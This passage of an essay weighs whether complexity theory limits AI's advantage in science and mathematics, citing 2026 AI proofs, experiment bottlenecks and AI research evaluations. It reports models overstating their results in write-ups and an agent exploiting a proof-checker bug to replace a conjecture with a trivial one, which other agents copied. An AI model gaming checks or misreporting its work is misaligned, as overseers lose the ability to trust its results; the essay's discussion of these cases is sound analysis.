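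Experiments take time as well. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI could propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms much faster than people can, but testing them would still mean waiting for chemical reactions and living organisms. Suppose a project needs seven months of thinking and three months of growing cells. An AI that thinks a million times as fast as people would shorten it from ten months to about three. The AI may save more time by choosing more informative experiments, running them in parallel, or replacing some with simulations, though simulations work only where they are precise enough.

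Science also tends to require more effort over time. A 2020 estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that, at recent growth rates, the number of artificial researchers would grow 18-fold in little more than a year at constant cost. They add that this estimate accounts only for the thinking, and that whether experiments would also speed up depends on the field.

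So some of what Naam attributes to complexity may be due to missing data or slow experiments. By contrast, the data seems to have been sufficient for many natural proteins, because AlphaFold could predict their structures after learning from known structures and related sequences.

### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is a good test of Myhrvold's claim because it needs few experiments and proofs are easy to check. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of length n. Gödel thought that if this took only about n or n² steps, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. The problem is NP-complete in standard proof systems, so worst-case theory gives no reason to expect machines to be good at it.

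On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The results include a faster method for multiplying matrices and a proof that small random errors can always be eliminated from programs that use very little memory without using much more memory.

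One proof produced by an AI model rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions in number theory. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the original proof was eight pages long, and the mathematician Ben Green later shortened it to five. If each page holds 3,000 characters drawn from 30 symbols, there are about 10^22,000 possible five-page texts. The model can't have searched them all, so it must have used regularities in how proofs work.

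The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P ≠ NP, since they are easy to check but took decades to find. But people can fail to solve a problem for decades without it being hard for every algorithm. A model found this proof, which is evidence that people had been searching badly. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* describes another case, a counterexample to an old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Most mathematicians who worked on the conjecture had believed it and tried to prove it. Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's output, attributes its success partly to persisting with approaches that a person might have dismissed, which fits Aaronson's remark about better heuristics.

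AI can help produce long proofs as well as short ones. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI-assisted proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis in November came with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code.

These successes concern problems that people chose. The problems were harder than typical exercises, because mathematicians had failed to solve them, but mathematicians tend to pose questions that connect to existing theory and that they expect to have an understandable answer. Other statements are far less likely to have a proof. For example, almost all strings cannot be printed by any program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that any fixed, consistent set of axioms can prove this about a particular string only up to a certain length. A prover limited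 to those axioms would fail on every longer string, but hardly anyone wants these proofs.

The October results support premises 3 and 4 for part of mathematics and count strongly against Myhrvold's claim that hard problems protect people's work, but they don't show that most problems mathematicians care about are easy. About 91% of the problems in the release had no reported progress, and a single prompt is too little effort to tell whether they are hard, impossible to settle from the usual axioms, or just unsolved so far.

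### Open-ended research

AI has done less well on research where the question and the standard of success are less clear. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

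Complexity theory is a poor explanation for these failures. People had already found the training method that the models were meant to match, so finding such a method was feasible. Performance is also changing too quickly for a fixed limit to explain it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that models were improving even on tasks that are hard to score.

A better explanation is that research often lacks a fast and reliable check. Mathematicians had verified Claude Fable 5's result on the Jacobian conjecture by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). But testing a training method may require an expensive experiment, and judging whether a research question was worth asking may take years. Without a quick check, much research isn't an NP problem in its natural form.

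When the check is unreliable, an agent may find an easy way to pass it without solving the problem. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others objected and tried to alert the organisers.

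The results in mathematics are also some evidence against another proposed limit, that AI trained on human writing can't form fundamentally new concepts. Genewein and colleagues, who discuss this hypothesis, think a model trained only on science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity. But the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a new kind of code that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called "alien craziness". So models can produce ideas that experts find unfamiliar, at least in mathematics. This is weaker evidence about physics, where an agent must also discover which concepts fit the world.

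### Absolute limits and relative advantage

If P ≠ NP, no ordinary computer, however intelligent its program, can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time. Other limits, which also apply to AI models, don't depend on an unproved conjecture. No algorithm can solve the halting problem. One of OpenAI's October results, proved by an AI model, shows that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in rational numbers.

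A proof that P = NP would remove the first of these limits but might not give anyone a usable algorithm. In an interview for *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), the cryptographer Nicky Mouha says such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

All these results compare an agent with a perfect solver, so very little follows from them about the difference between two imperfect agents, such as a company of people and a collection of AI systems. To prove that complexity theory limits an AI's advantage at a particular task, someone would have to show that the instances that arise are hard, that approximate answers are of little use, and that the AI can't reach its goal in another way. For example, guessing the key to a sound cipher is hard, and a nearly correct key is usually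 useless, but an agent that wants to read the messages may still be able to steal the key.
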